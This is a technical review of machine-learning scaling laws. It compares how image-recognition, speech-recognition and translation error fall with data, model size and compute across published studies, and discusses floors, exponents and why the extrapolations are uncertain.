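*StableTTA* (2026) reports accuracies of about 96%, nominally past the 5% error target, for a method that adapts existing networks at test time without further training. The same method raises the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, from 56.5% to 89.3%. Such a large gain on such an old network comes from the testing method, so these results are not evidence that more data and larger models can reach 5% error.

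The target may have been too strict, even leaving aside mislabelled test images. Baidu's researchers took it from a 2015 report on the ImageNet competition. The report's well-known human error rate of 5.1% is for top-5 error, while their projection is for top-1. Ordinary networks fell below 5% top-5 error long ago. ConvNeXt-Large, one of the unmodified networks listed in *StableTTA*, has a top-5 error of 3.0%.

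The speech and translation targets are harder to check. Baidu tested its speech models on its own validation recordings and counted translation errors by word piece, a measure that changes with the vocabulary. Published scores that use other recordings or other measures of translation quality therefore cannot be used to tell whether a model has reached Baidu's targets of 4% error for speech and 12% for translation.

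## How fast has image-recognition error fallen with compute?

Baidu measured image-recognition error only against data, but other researchers have since measured it against compute. Those who fitted a straight line to the total error found ImageNet exponents between 0.07 and 0.16, which imply that a tenfold cut in error takes between two million and 10^14 times as much compute. Those who allowed for a floor mostly found exponents above 0.2, which imply multiples in the tens of thousands or less, but only for cutting the part of the error above the floor.

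### Image-text models in 2025

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed recent measurements in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They trained two kinds of model, CLIP and MaMMUT, on images and captions from the web. CLIP uses one network to convert an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for text. Training brings the two lists closer together when the caption belongs to the image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. MaMMUT learns to write captions as well as match them to images.

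The team trained 15 model configurations for a range of lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion image-caption pairs, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each run. The main dataset, DataComp-1.4B, has 1.4 billion pairs, so even the longest of these runs used each pair only about twice. They then took the lowest error at each level of compute and fitted this curve:

error = A × (C + B)^(−b) + E

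E is the curve's floor, and B flattens the start of the curve, where models do little better than guessing. The team fitted the curve for two learning-rate schedules. In the cosine schedule, the adjustments to the model shrink gradually over the run. In the constant schedule, they stay the same size, so one long run also supplies the results for all the shorter ones, which saves 98% of the compute.

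| Model | Schedule | Exponent b | Floor | Compute multiple above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Cosine | 0.227 | 11.1% | 25,000 |
| MaMMUT | Cosine | 0.233 | 7.6% | 20,000 |
| CLIP | Constant | 0.168 | 12.1% | 900,000 |
| MaMMUT | Constant | 0.379 | 19.8% | 430 |

With the cosine schedule, the CLIP curve gives an error of 20.3% at 2.1 × 10^21 operations. More compute can remove at most 9.2 points of this, because the curve levels off at 11.1%. Removing nine-tenths of those 9.2 points would take 25,000 times the compute and leave an error of 12.0%. No amount of compute would halve the total error. MaMMUT's error at the same compute is 18.3%, and halving it would take about 4,000 times as much compute. A tenfold cut in total error is impossible on either curve.

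The evidence for some kind of floor is good. The team fitted the curve to runs that used less compute and then used it to predict runs that used more. The version with a floor predicted them better. For two large MaMMUT models, the predicted accuracies were 77.7% and 80.1%, and the measured accuracies were 78.4% and 79.5%.

The height of the floor is much less certain. Changing only the schedule moved MaMMUT's floor from 7.6% to 19.8% and its multiple from 20,000 to 430. A higher floor comes with a higher exponent because it leaves less error above it, and that remainder has to shrink faster to fit the same measurements. The team's longest-trained MaMMUT model has an error of 19.7%, so 19.8% cannot be the lowest error MaMMUT can reach.

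The two models' curves also cross somewhere between 10^19 and 10^20 operations, with CLIP having the lower error before that point and MaMMUT after it. A developer who compared the designs at small scale would therefore have chosen the one with the higher error at large scale. This contradicts the conclusion of Hestness and colleagues that a design that wins on small datasets should keep its lead on large ones.

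### Why straight lines give smaller exponents

Many studies fit a power law without a floor. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, did so for 90 small networks of a kind that might run on a microcontroller. They trained 18 sizes, each with five random seeds, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Error fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.156 for a plain convolutional network and 0.106 for MobileNetV2, a design for phones.

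Every network made 200 passes over the same 50,000 images, so training compute was proportional to the operations per image, which the paper lists. Fitting error against those figures gives compute exponents of about 0.153 for the plain network and 0.094 for MobileNetV2. At those exponents, a tenfold cut in error would take about 3 million times as much compute for the plain network and about 40 billion times as much for MobileNetV2.

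But the points lie on a curve. The compute exponent is 0.22 between the two smallest plain networks and 0.10 between the two largest. Extrapolating from the small networks alone suggests that a tenfold cut in error takes 35,000 times as much compute, while extrapolating from the large ones alone suggests 10 billion times as much. Subtracting a floor of 20% from every error nearly straightens the curve. The remaining error has an exponent of about 0.38, so cutting it tenfold takes only about 430 times as much compute. Much of the floor probably comes from the fixed training set of 50,000 images, because a larger network cannot learn information that those images lack.

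The same bend appears at much larger scale. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained Transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images, most of them from a private Google collection. Error followed a power law over about a hundredfold range of compute and flattened below and above that range. They described this curve with the formula that Nezhurina and colleagues later used.

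Their published results show how quickly the slope changes. The table below gives 10-shot error. To measure it, they froze each network and fitted a simple classifier to ten labelled ImageNet photographs per class. Compute is the number of operations per image multiplied by the number of images processed in training.

| Model | Parameters | Compute relative to the first row | 10-shot error | Exponent since the previous row |
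|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 87 million | 1 | 49.9% | |
| L/16 | 303 million | 94 | 23.2% | 0.17 |
| g/14 | 1.0 billion | 1,230 | 16.7% | 0.13 |
| G/14 | 1.8 billion | 9,250 | 15.1% | 0.05 |

With an exponent of 0.17, a tenfold cut in error takes under a million times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.05, it takes 10^20 times as much. Both exponents describe the same family of models on the same test. If the error curve has a floor, neither multiple is reliable, because the curve keeps flattening as the error approaches the floor.

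In these results, extra compute helped only when there was enough data. Zhai and colleagues trained the L/16 model for ten times as many steps on 30 million images, and its 10-shot error rose from 27.8% to 32.8%. With 3 billion images, the same increase in training lowered the error from 23.2% to 18.5%.

### How training data changes the exponent

In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues compared their own CLIP models with three from OpenAI. They trained theirs on subsets of up to 2.3 billion image-caption pairs from LAION, a public collection, while OpenAI had used a private set of 400 million pairs. The architectures were the same and the training recipes nearly so. The main difference in recipe was the batch size, which changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in control runs.

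They divided the range of compute into bins, took the best model in each, and fitted a straight line without a floor. They did this for classification and for retrieval, in which the model has to find the image that matches a caption. Retrieval fails if the right image is not among the model's first five choices.

| Task | Exponent, LAION data | Multiple | Exponent, OpenAI data | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
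| ImageNet classification | 0.11 | 10^9 | 0.16 | 10^6.3 |
| Altered and unusual ImageNet-style images | 0.13 | 10^7.7 | 0.24 | 10^4.2 |
| Retrieval, MS-COCO | 0.08 | 10^12.5 | 0.05 | 10^20 |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | 0.19 | 10^5.3 | 0.10 | 10^10 |

On ImageNet, the compute multiple needed for a tenfold cut in error is nearly 700 times smaller with OpenAI's data than with LAION's. For retrieval, the multiple is smaller with LAION's data, and the gap is even larger. Neither dataset is better on both tasks, and a compute exponent measured on one task is a poor guide to the exponent on another, even for the same model.

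Here the choice of data appears to affect the exponent, whereas in Baidu's experiments the architecture and optimizer mostly affected the prefactor. Cherti and colleagues therefore suggest that dataset builders measure how error falls with scale on many tasks before choosing a design.

The exact exponents are less reliable than their ordering. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and because the formula has no floor, a dataset that only lowers the floor would also appear to have a steeper slope. The 0.11 for LAION is about what a curve with a floor would produce. The later CLIP curve for DataComp has an exponent of 0.227 above its floor, but the slope of its total error is only 0.10 at 2.1 × 10^21 operations, because the floor makes up more than half of the error there.

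Cherti and colleagues had trained some models on 34 billion samples from about 2 billion pairs, and that much repetition can slow improvement. Nezhurina and colleagues made the same comparison with many more runs and found that, with little or no repetition, LAION's data still did worse than OpenAI's on classification and better on retrieval. DataComp-1.4B matched OpenAI's data on classification and LAION's on retrieval, so one dataset can do well on both. A third public dataset, DFN-1.4B, beat DataComp and LAION on both tasks, though Nezhurina's team tested it only up to about 10^20 operations.

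The training method can also change the slope. *Model Steering* (2025) describes a way to train CLIP with help from an existing model, and reports that ImageNet error falls more steeply with compute than under standard CLIP training.

### Fitting data and model size together

A floor can come from too little data, too small a model, or the task itself. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* separates the three. The researchers trained a ResNet on ImageNet in every combination of seven network sizes and seven dataset sizes. The largest network had about 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the largest dataset had 64 times as many images. They kept settings such as the learning rate fixed throughout. Well below the level of random guessing, their formula makes the error roughly proportional to

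n^(−0.75) + k × m^(−0.61) + c

where n is the number of images, m is the number of parameters, and k and c are constants. If either n or m stays fixed, its term becomes a floor for the other.

The formula also gives a compute exponent for a developer who balances the two:

- For a fixed number of passes over the data, training compute C is proportional to m × n.
- The error for a given C is lowest when both falling terms shrink at the same rate, so n^0.75 must grow in proportion to m^0.61.
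- The number of images n then grows as C^(0.61/(0.75 + 0.61)), or C^0.45.
- Both terms therefore fall as C^(−0.75 × 0.45), or C^(−0.34).

At an exponent of 0.34, a tenfold cut in the error above the floor takes roughly 900 times the compute. Of the ImageNet measurements, with or without a well-tuned schedule, only MaMMUT's has a smaller multiple, 430, and both come with a high floor.

The fitted constants put this floor at about 20% error.

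The 20% floor was a limit of that ResNet and its fixed settings. The paper describes it as intrinsic to the dataset, but the ViT-5 Transformer later reached 14% error after training on the same ImageNet photographs. The formula predicted error well over a hundredfold increase in compute, but that does not guarantee that its floor is right. When the researchers fitted it only to networks up to a sixteenth of full size and datasets up to an eighth, its predictions for the larger ones were off by 4.5% on average.

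Other studies find similar exponents when they separate the limits. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) found a data exponent of about 0.65 for Transformers on 10-shot ImageNet error. On CIFAR-100, the joint formula gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size, more than three times the 0.156 that Alnemari and colleagues got by fitting a straight line.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, examined which errors make up a floor. They tested 26 published models from the InternVL and QwenVL families that answer questions about high-resolution images. Their formula has a floor, a term that falls with language-model size, and a term that falls with the number of pieces into which the model divides the image. The median exponent for model size was 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for QwenVL. Cutting the model-size term tenfold would take a model 180,000 times as large for InternVL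 and 50 times as large for QwenVL. The QwenVL figure rests on only five fits, because three others hit the edge of the search range.

They then followed individual questions across all the sizes and image resolutions of each model series. In about 31% of cases, the series answered the question correctly less than a fifth of the time. On these questions, going from the quarter of configurations that used the least compute to the quarter that used the most raised the average probability of the right answer by only 0.014, compared with 0.239 for questions of medium difficulty. Reasoning about aerial and satellite images was the worst category, with a fitted error floor of 78%. An average exponent therefore combines questions that improve steadily with others that hardly improve.

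### A regression across published systems

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) searched 1,058 papers for the error and computing requirements of published systems and fitted lines to the data, without training any models themselves. Most papers gave too little detail, so the main ImageNet result is based on 51 models.

The fitted slope is 0.11. Thompson and colleagues define performance as the inverse of error, so this means compute grows with about the ninth power of performance. A tenfold cut in error therefore takes about 10^9 times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the power runs from 7 to 13.9, which puts the compute needed for that cut between ten million and 80 trillion times as much. Compute explains 43% of the variance in the models' performance.

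Compute here means the operations in a single pass through the network, roughly the number needed to classify one image. The multiple of 10^9 therefore applies to a single pass, not to training. Training compute would grow faster if developers also trained the larger networks on more images.

The team's other measure, hardware burden, does concern training. It is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. Enough papers reported these figures for the team to cover other tasks as well.

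| Benchmark | Models | Slope | Power of performance | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 13 | 0.07 | about 14 | 10^14 |
| SQuAD question answering | 16 | 0.13 | 7.7 | 5 × 10^7 |
| MS COCO object detection | 33 | 0.02 | about 50 | 10^50 |
| CoNLL 2003, tagging names in text | 13 | 0.02 | about 50 | 10^50 |
| WMT 2014 translation, English to French | 13 | 0.02 | about 50 | 10^50 |

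The compute multiples of 10^50 mean little as forecasts. A slope that rounds to 0.02 could be between 0.015 and 0.025, so rounding alone could put the multiple anywhere from 10^40 to 10^67. The ImageNet slope of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.02 and is based on only 13 models, so its 95% interval allows multiples from about 10^9 to more than 10^30.

Thompson and colleagues compare these slopes with a theoretical best case. If a model's parameters grow in proportion to its training examples, compute grows with the square of the number of examples. At the theoretical data exponent of 0.5, a tenfold cut in error takes 100 times the examples and therefore 10,000 times the compute, so compute grows with the fourth power of performance. They conclude that deep learning needs a lot of compute by design, but that much more efficient methods may be possible. The argument is about the root mean squared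 error of a numerical estimate, so it does not strictly limit how fast classification error can fall.

### How a survey differs from an experiment

In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the method fixed and change only the scale, so the slope estimates what a developer would gain by scaling up that method. The systems in a survey also differ in architecture, training data, tuning and year of publication, which can bias the slope in either direction.

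Newer systems tend to use both more compute and better methods, so a regression on compute alone can attribute gains from better methods to compute. This makes the slope too steep and the multiple too small. Thompson and colleagues checked for this bias by adding the year of publication to the regression. The slope stayed at 0.11, and the share of variance explained rose from 43% to 55%. Three years of better methods reduced error about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The year is only a rough proxy for the quality of a method, but the check suggests the bias was modest.

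Inaccurate compute figures have the opposite effect because they scatter the points sideways, which flattens the fitted line and raises the estimated compute multiple. Hardware burden is especially prone to this because it counts the operations the processors could have done in the time, including while they were waiting for data. This may partly explain why its ImageNet slope is lower than the slope for operations per pass.

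A survey also includes many systems not designed to get the lowest error for their compute. The regression line runs through the middle of all the systems, whereas Cherti and colleagues and Nezhurina and colleagues used only the best model at each level of compute. When Thompson and colleagues fitted a line near the best tenth of the models, the dependence rose from the 9th power to the 11th.

### Polynomial and exponential extrapolation

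For distant targets, the choice of curve matters even more than these biases. Thompson and colleagues projected the hardware burden with two curves. The polynomial curve is an ordinary power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies performance by the same factor. In the exponential curve, each tenfold increase adds the same amount to performance. On the 13 ImageNet models, the polynomial explains 45% of the variance and the exponential 48%, so we can't tell from these data which is right.

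The lowest error in their data was 11.5%, which is a performance of 1/0.115, or 8.7. An error of 1% is a performance of 100. The two curves reach it as follows:

- **Polynomial:** performance must rise 11.5-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^0.07, or 1.17, so this takes about 15 tenfold increases.
- **Exponential:** performance must rise by 91.3. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.87, so this takes about 105 tenfold increases.

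| ImageNet error | Polynomial (gigaflops) | Exponential (gigaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| 5% | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| 1% | 10^28 | 10^120 |

A gigaflop here is a billion operations, so even the polynomial estimate for 1% error is 10^37 operations, about 20 billion times the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026. Thompson and colleagues put the cost of that much computation at 10^20 dollars. They presented the figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend this much.

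Error has fallen since then, with less compute than either curve implies. In 2021, the largest model of Zhai and colleagues reached 9.55% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Under the polynomial curve, reaching that error would take 14 times as much compute as reaching 11.5%, and under the exponential curve about 110 times as much. Based on the operations per image and the number of images, training the model took about 6 × 10^13 gigaflops, less than the 10^14 that Thompson and colleagues list for 11.5%. The comparison is rough because their figure counts hardware capacity and is rounded to a power of ten. Still, the improvement probably came more from a better architecture and 3 billion training images than from additional compute.

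StableTTA's nominal error of about 4% does not test either curve, because the method involves no further training.

### Where the estimates agree

The ImageNet fits give very different estimates of the compute needed for a tenfold cut in error, but much closer estimates for a small cut. The table shows each fit's estimates for a system with 20% error.

| Fit | Exponent | Floor | Compute to reach 15% | Compute to reach 2% |
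|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nezhurina and colleagues, CLIP | 0.227 | 11.1% | 38× | impossible |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, MaMMUT | 0.233 | 7.6% | 9× | impossible |
| Cherti and colleagues, LAION data | 0.11 | none | 14× | 10^9 |
| Cherti and colleagues, OpenAI data | 0.16 | none | 6× | 10^6.3 |
| Thompson and colleagues, operations per pass | 0.11 | none | 14× | 10^9 |
| Thompson and colleagues, hardware burden | 0.07 | none | 61× | 10^14 |

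The estimates for reaching 15% error all lie between 6 and 61 times the compute, even though the fits cover different models, training data and measures of compute. This range includes a measured result from Zhai and colleagues, whose Transformers went from 20.3% to 15.1% 10-shot error with 33 times the compute. For 2% error, the estimates run from two million to 10^14 times the compute, and in the fits with a floor, no amount of compute is enough. None of these studies measured an ImageNet error close to 2%.

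## What do later measurements show for speech and translation?

In Baidu's 2017 study, a tenfold cut in errors took about 2,000 times the data for speech recognition and 65 million times for translation. In later speech studies it took roughly 1,000 to 70,000 times the data, but the multiple grows enormously once the curve bends. Later translation studies give multiples of 200 to 120,000, but they measured loss instead of wrong words, and mistakes are much harder to count in a translation than in a transcript.

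### Word error and hours of audio

The standard measure of a speech recognizer is its word error rate. A program lines up the recognizer's transcript with a correct one, counts the words the recognizer replaced, left out or added, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. Added words can push the rate above 100%. Differences in formatting also count as errors, even when a reader would accept them, so researchers usually convert both transcripts to a standard form first. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of speech recognizers, does this for every system. On several datasets, standardizing the text lowered the measured error of OpenAI's Whisper model by up to half.

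Whisper is a Transformer that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) plots Whisper's word error rate in each language against the hours of training audio in that language. The test recordings came from FLEURS, which has the same sentences in 102 languages. On logarithmic axes, a straight line with no floor explained 83% of the variation, and error halved for every 16-fold increase in hours. Halving error takes 2^(1/b) times the data, so the exponent b is 0.25 and a tenfold cut takes 10,000 times the audio.

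This line compares different languages within one trained model, so it doesn't measure what a developer would gain by collecting more audio in a single language. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than the line predicts. They have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data, so training on other languages may have helped Whisper less with these four. The model's size is also the same at every point, so the line gives no compute exponent.

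In a larger study on the same test, *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship between training hours and error. They trained a family of multilingual models on public data, and hours per language explained only about half of the variation in error. Their main training set had 73,000 hours of English and 700 of Italian. An exponent of 0.25 would make the English error less than a third of the Italian one, but their largest model had error rates of 7.7% on English and 9.8% on Italian. They point to spelling, since Italian words sound much as they look and English words often don't. Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Data Scaling*, likewise found that a language's structure and spelling have more effect than the amount of training data on which word pieces a recognizer uses.

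Training the same model on more and more audio is a more direct test. Radford's team did this with a 769-million-parameter version of Whisper. The exponents below are calculated from their error rates.

| Hours of audio | English word error | Exponent since previous row | Multilingual word error | Exponent since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | | 92.4% | |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 0.64 | 72.7% | 0.35 |
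| 13,621 | 14.4% | 0.44 | 56.6% | 0.36 |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 0.23 | 45.0% | 0.33 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 0.17 | 36.4% | 0.31 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 0.04 | 29.2% | 0.09 |

Up to 54,486 hours of audio, the multilingual exponent averages 0.34, which means a tenfold cut in error would take about 950 times as much data. Over the last increase in data, the exponent drops to 0.087, and the multiple rises to 3 × 10^11. Radford and colleagues give two possible reasons. The model may have been too small or too briefly trained to use all the audio, or speech recognition may be near the limit of what more data can improve. We can't tell which from their experiment because the model's size never changed.

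The six measurements in the English column support very different data multiples, depending on whether error levels off at a floor of 9.8%. Extending the last step as a straight line gives a multiple of 10^26. If 9.8% is subtracted from every error, the remainder shrinks almost in proportion to the hours of audio, with an exponent near 1, so cutting that remainder tenfold takes about 10 times as much data.

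Some evidence suggests that Whisper was close to a floor, since professional transcribers did only a fraction of a percentage point better on 25 recordings. But human performance has been a poor guide to the floor before. In 2015, the Deep Speech 2 team reported 5.3% word error on clean read speech, against 5.8% for people, and suspected that a general system had little room left to improve. By 2021 the best system had reached 1.4%. Fitting a formula with a floor also doesn't show that the floor is real. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) fitted such a formula to curves that had no floor, and the fit still produced one, with a share of between 1% and 98% depending on the shape of the curve.

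A small experiment gives an exponent within the earlier range. *Neyshekar* (2026) describes a collection of Persian recordings and uses it to fine-tune a small version of Whisper. Increasing the data from 5 to 91.5 hours, with the same number of training updates, lowered word error from 26.3% to 14.5%. The exponent is 0.21, and at that rate a tenfold cut in error would take 70,000 times as much data, though this estimate comes from one run at each size and from a model that had already learned a lot about speech.

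### Larger speech models

The OWLS models range from 250 million to 18 billion parameters. All were trained for the same number of steps, so compute grew roughly in proportion to model size. For each language, Chen and colleagues fitted word error as a power law in the number of parameters, with no constant term for irreducible error. The fits explained about 95% of the variation.

The slope still changes with model size. Average word error on six English benchmarks fell from 12.1% to 6.3% between the 250-million-parameter model and the 9-billion-parameter one, which implies an exponent of 0.18 and a multiple of about 300,000 for a tenfold cut in error. Between 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, word error fell by only 11.3%, which implies an exponent of 0.08 and a multiple of more than 10^12.

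In languages with little training data, speech recognition kept improving for longer as models grew. On Georgian, with 90 hours of training audio, the word error rate fell from 106% to 45% as the model grew from 1 billion to 18 billion parameters, an exponent of 0.30. The exponent for English was 0.08 over the same range. A larger recognizer may therefore be worthwhile for Georgian but not for English, where the remaining errors are fewer and harder to remove.

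Chen's team also varied the amount of audio used to train a model of 1 billion parameters. In many languages, error stopped falling well before the full 180,000 hours. It then fell sharply in Korean, Polish and Dutch when the team added another 180,000 hours from YouTube, and they concluded that more data helps little unless it is also more varied. The evidence from Korean is ambiguous because the new audio multiplied the hours of Korean by 12. Dutch is a better example, since its hours grew by only 70%.

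Direct measurements of speech against compute are scarcer. Peñaloza reviewed 172 speech-recognition studies to fit scaling laws and found that missing figures for training compute were one of the main obstacles. Droppo and Elibol (2021) did measure compute in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, but they trained their LSTMs and Transformers to predict the next moments of sound from the previous ones, not to transcribe speech. They used up to 23,000 hours of voice commands for training and measured loss as the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual sound features.

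Droppo and Elibol fitted a loss floor of 0.306 for both Transformers and LSTMs. The compute exponent for the loss above that floor was 0.197 for Transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, so cutting that part of the loss tenfold takes about 120,000 times the compute with a Transformer and 970,000 times with an LSTM. Here the architecture changed the slope of the curve as well as its height. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the Transformer's steeper curve favours it at large ones. They left the relationship between this loss and the number of wrong words to future work.

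The same paper has a data exponent of 0.019, which would imply that a tenfold cut in loss takes 10^51 times as much data. That exponent describes the total loss, which the published constants put at about 0.335 with 180 hours of audio. The exponent is tiny because the fit has a floor of 0.316, so unlimited data could remove only 6% of the loss.

### Encoder and decoder size in translation

A typical translation model has an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the depth of each from 2 to 64 layers. They trained on 2.2 billion pairs of English and German sentences, enough to keep data from being the bottleneck. Total size alone didn't predict the loss, so they gave each part its own exponent:

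loss = A × E^(−p) × D^(−q) + floor

E and D are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and the decoder. The formula explained more than 99% of the variation on the web test sets, and it predicted the loss of models larger than those used to fit it.

If both parts grow together, their exponents add. For illustration, if the encoder's exponent p is 0.2 and the decoder's exponent q is 0.3, cutting the reducible loss tenfold means multiplying the parameters of both parts by 100, of the decoder alone by about 2,150, or of the encoder alone by 100,000. The decoder's measured exponent was larger on every test set, yet many developers were pairing a deep encoder with a shallow decoder because that combination runs faster. For a fixed total number of parameters, the best split gives each part a share proportional to its exponent, and growing both by equal numbers of layers came very close to that.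 *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) adopted this proportional growth for models that handle several languages.

The exponents also depended on which language the test sentences were originally written in. Some test sets paired natural English with a professional German translation, and others paired original German with an English translation. For translation into German, a model 2.5 times as large as the baseline was enough to bring the reducible loss below 0.05 on every test set of translated German. Reaching that loss on original German took a model 11 times as large as the baseline. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform, which makes it easier to predict.

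### Data and parameters together

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, varied training data and model size together. Their small models had 393,000 to 56 million parameters and were trained on up to 51 million sentence pairs. They fitted loss with a formula that has separate exponents for data and parameters but no constant term for irreducible loss.

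Under that formula, a tenfold cut in loss requires data and parameters to each grow by their own multiple, because otherwise the one that grew too little limits the improvement. With a fixed number of passes over the data, compute grows by the product of the two multiples.

| Language pair | Data exponent | Data multiple | Parameter exponent | Parameter multiple | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
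| Russian to English | 0.38 | 430 | 0.11 | 1.2 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^11 |
| German to English | 0.35 | 720 | 0.13 | 5 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Chinese to English | 0.43 | 210 | 0.12 | 2 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^10 |

The compute exponents are between 0.085 and 0.095. The extra data seems to add little compute, and nearly all of the increase comes from the larger model. For German, cutting the error tenfold from that of the largest model tested would need almost 3 × 10^15 parameters.

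Gordon and colleagues found that the exponents barely changed when they refitted the formula to small subsets of the data. But with about 3% of the Russian data, the parameter exponent shifted by 0.024, enough to change the multiple of parameters needed for a tenfold cut in loss at least 40-fold. A more basic problem is that the formula has no floor on loss. The straight line must flatten at some point, because a loss of zero would require the model to predict a translator's exact words every time.

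### Noise, architecture and the data exponent

Bad training data might be expected to make a learning curve shallower. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, tested this with 20 learning curves, most of them for English to German, using up to 512 million sentence pairs. They fitted the loss with the formula

loss = A × (1/D + C)^b

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and C depends on the model's capacity. With little data, the loss falls as a power law with exponent b. With a great deal, it levels off at A × C^b, which acts as a floor for a model of that size.

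| What they varied | Shared exponent | Data multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.285 | 3,200 |
| Filtering of web data | 0.278 | 4,000 |
| Artificial noise | 0.296 | 2,400 |
| Machine-translated training sentences | about 0.197 | 120,000 |
| Ordinary sentence pairs, for comparison with the row above | 0.271 | 4,900 |

The architecture tests compared a standard encoder-decoder, a decoder-only model and a hybrid with an LSTM decoder. For the noise tests, the team scrambled 10% of the characters, deleted 15% of the words and mismatched 10% of the sentence pairs. In each group, a single exponent fitted all the curves well. This is weaker evidence than finding the same exponent in separate fits, because A and C could vary between curves and account for some of the differences.

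The changes can still do harm when the exponent stays the same. According to the fitted constants, a model trained on clean pairs levels off at a loss of about 0.87, while one trained with noise in the translations levels off at about 1.98. The ranking of architectures can also change with the amount of data. The decoder-only model has the lower loss only with fewer than about 9 million pairs.

Training on machine-translated data was the only change that clearly lowered the exponent. In this technique, called back-translation, a model translates real German text into English, and developers train on the resulting pairs. Using a larger model to make the translations lowered the loss but left the exponent near 0.2. Ghorbani's team had earlier found that, with back-translated training data, increasing model size stopped improving test loss at around 400 million parameters, roughly the size of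 the model that had produced the translations.

None of these data multiples comes from an observed tenfold fall. The standard model's loss fell only from about 2.0 to 0.88 as the data grew from 1 million to 512 million pairs, and by then it was almost at its floor.

### Why translation errors are hard to count

Measuring a tenfold cut in error requires a clear line between success and failure. Speech recognition nearly has one, because most recordings have one correct transcript. Translation doesn't. Ghorbani and colleagues note that a sentence has no single right translation, and that translators' choices vary with their aims. Token error, which Baidu used for translation, therefore counts a good synonym as a mistake. Loss has a similar problem, because a model that divides its probability evenly between two equally good words has a loss of 0.69 on that word, even though either choice would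 be correct.

Most of the later studies also report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference. A perfect translation in different words can score well below 100, so the distance from 100 isn't an error rate. In tests of English-to-German speech translation by Chen's team, increasing the model from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters raised BLEU from 16.6 to 28.9. The score rose by 74%, but the distance from 100 shrank by only 15%. The team fitted BLEU as a rising power law, and at this rate the score would pass its maximum of 100 with a model about 140 times larger than the 9-billion-parameter one.

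The relationship between BLEU and loss isn't settled either. Bansal and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship, Gordon's team an exponential one, and Ghorbani's team a power law on test sets where the German was the original text. On test sets where the German was a translation, loss kept falling as models grew, but BLEU scores eventually got worse. BLEURT, which scores translations with a trained neural network, showed the same pattern, so BLEU's reliance on matching words doesn't fully explain the decline. A developer who used loss to choose a model could pick one that translates worse.

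Newer scores follow human judgement more closely but still don't count failures. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes COMET, a neural network trained to predict the ratings people give to translations. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses two versions of COMET, along with marks out of 100 from Google's Gemini. Human reviewers who use a method called MQM record individual errors, which is much closer to what is needed to measure a tenfold cut in error. A developer could count the share of documents without a serious error and measure how it changes with compute. The floor on errors would still be uncertain, since *Translation Entropy* (2025) points out that the lowest achievable entropy of any language is unknown.

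### Does translation really improve more slowly than speech?

Part of the gap between speech and translation in Baidu's results comes from the choice of curve. When the plateau is subtracted, its fixed-size translation models have exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, similar to its speech exponents. Bansal's exponents of 0.27 to 0.30 also exclude the limit set by model size. Translation seems to improve with data about as fast as speech does until model size limits it.

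Later measurements also show no clear gap between translation and speech in how error falls with model size. The exponents for parameter count are 0.11 to 0.13 for translation and 0.08 to 0.18 for English speech. This comparison is loose because the translation figures are for loss and the speech figures are for wrong words.

A remaining gap could plausibly arise because a translator must choose words from its knowledge of the language, while a recognizer mostly needs to identify sounds. OWLS offers some support for this. In Chinese and Japanese, larger models were much better than small ones at choosing the right characters, which often depends on meaning. They were hardly better at matching speech to sounds when Chen's team ignored differences between writing systems.

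*GSLM2* (2026) adds evidence that sound itself doesn't produce a steep error curve. It trained models to continue speech, then tested their knowledge of language, for example by having them distinguish real words from invented ones. Error fell with hours of audio at exponents of only 0.040 to 0.060, so a tenfold cut would take 10^17 to 10^25 times as much audio. These exponents resemble those of text models, although random guessing gets about half the answers right on such tests, which leaves less error to remove.

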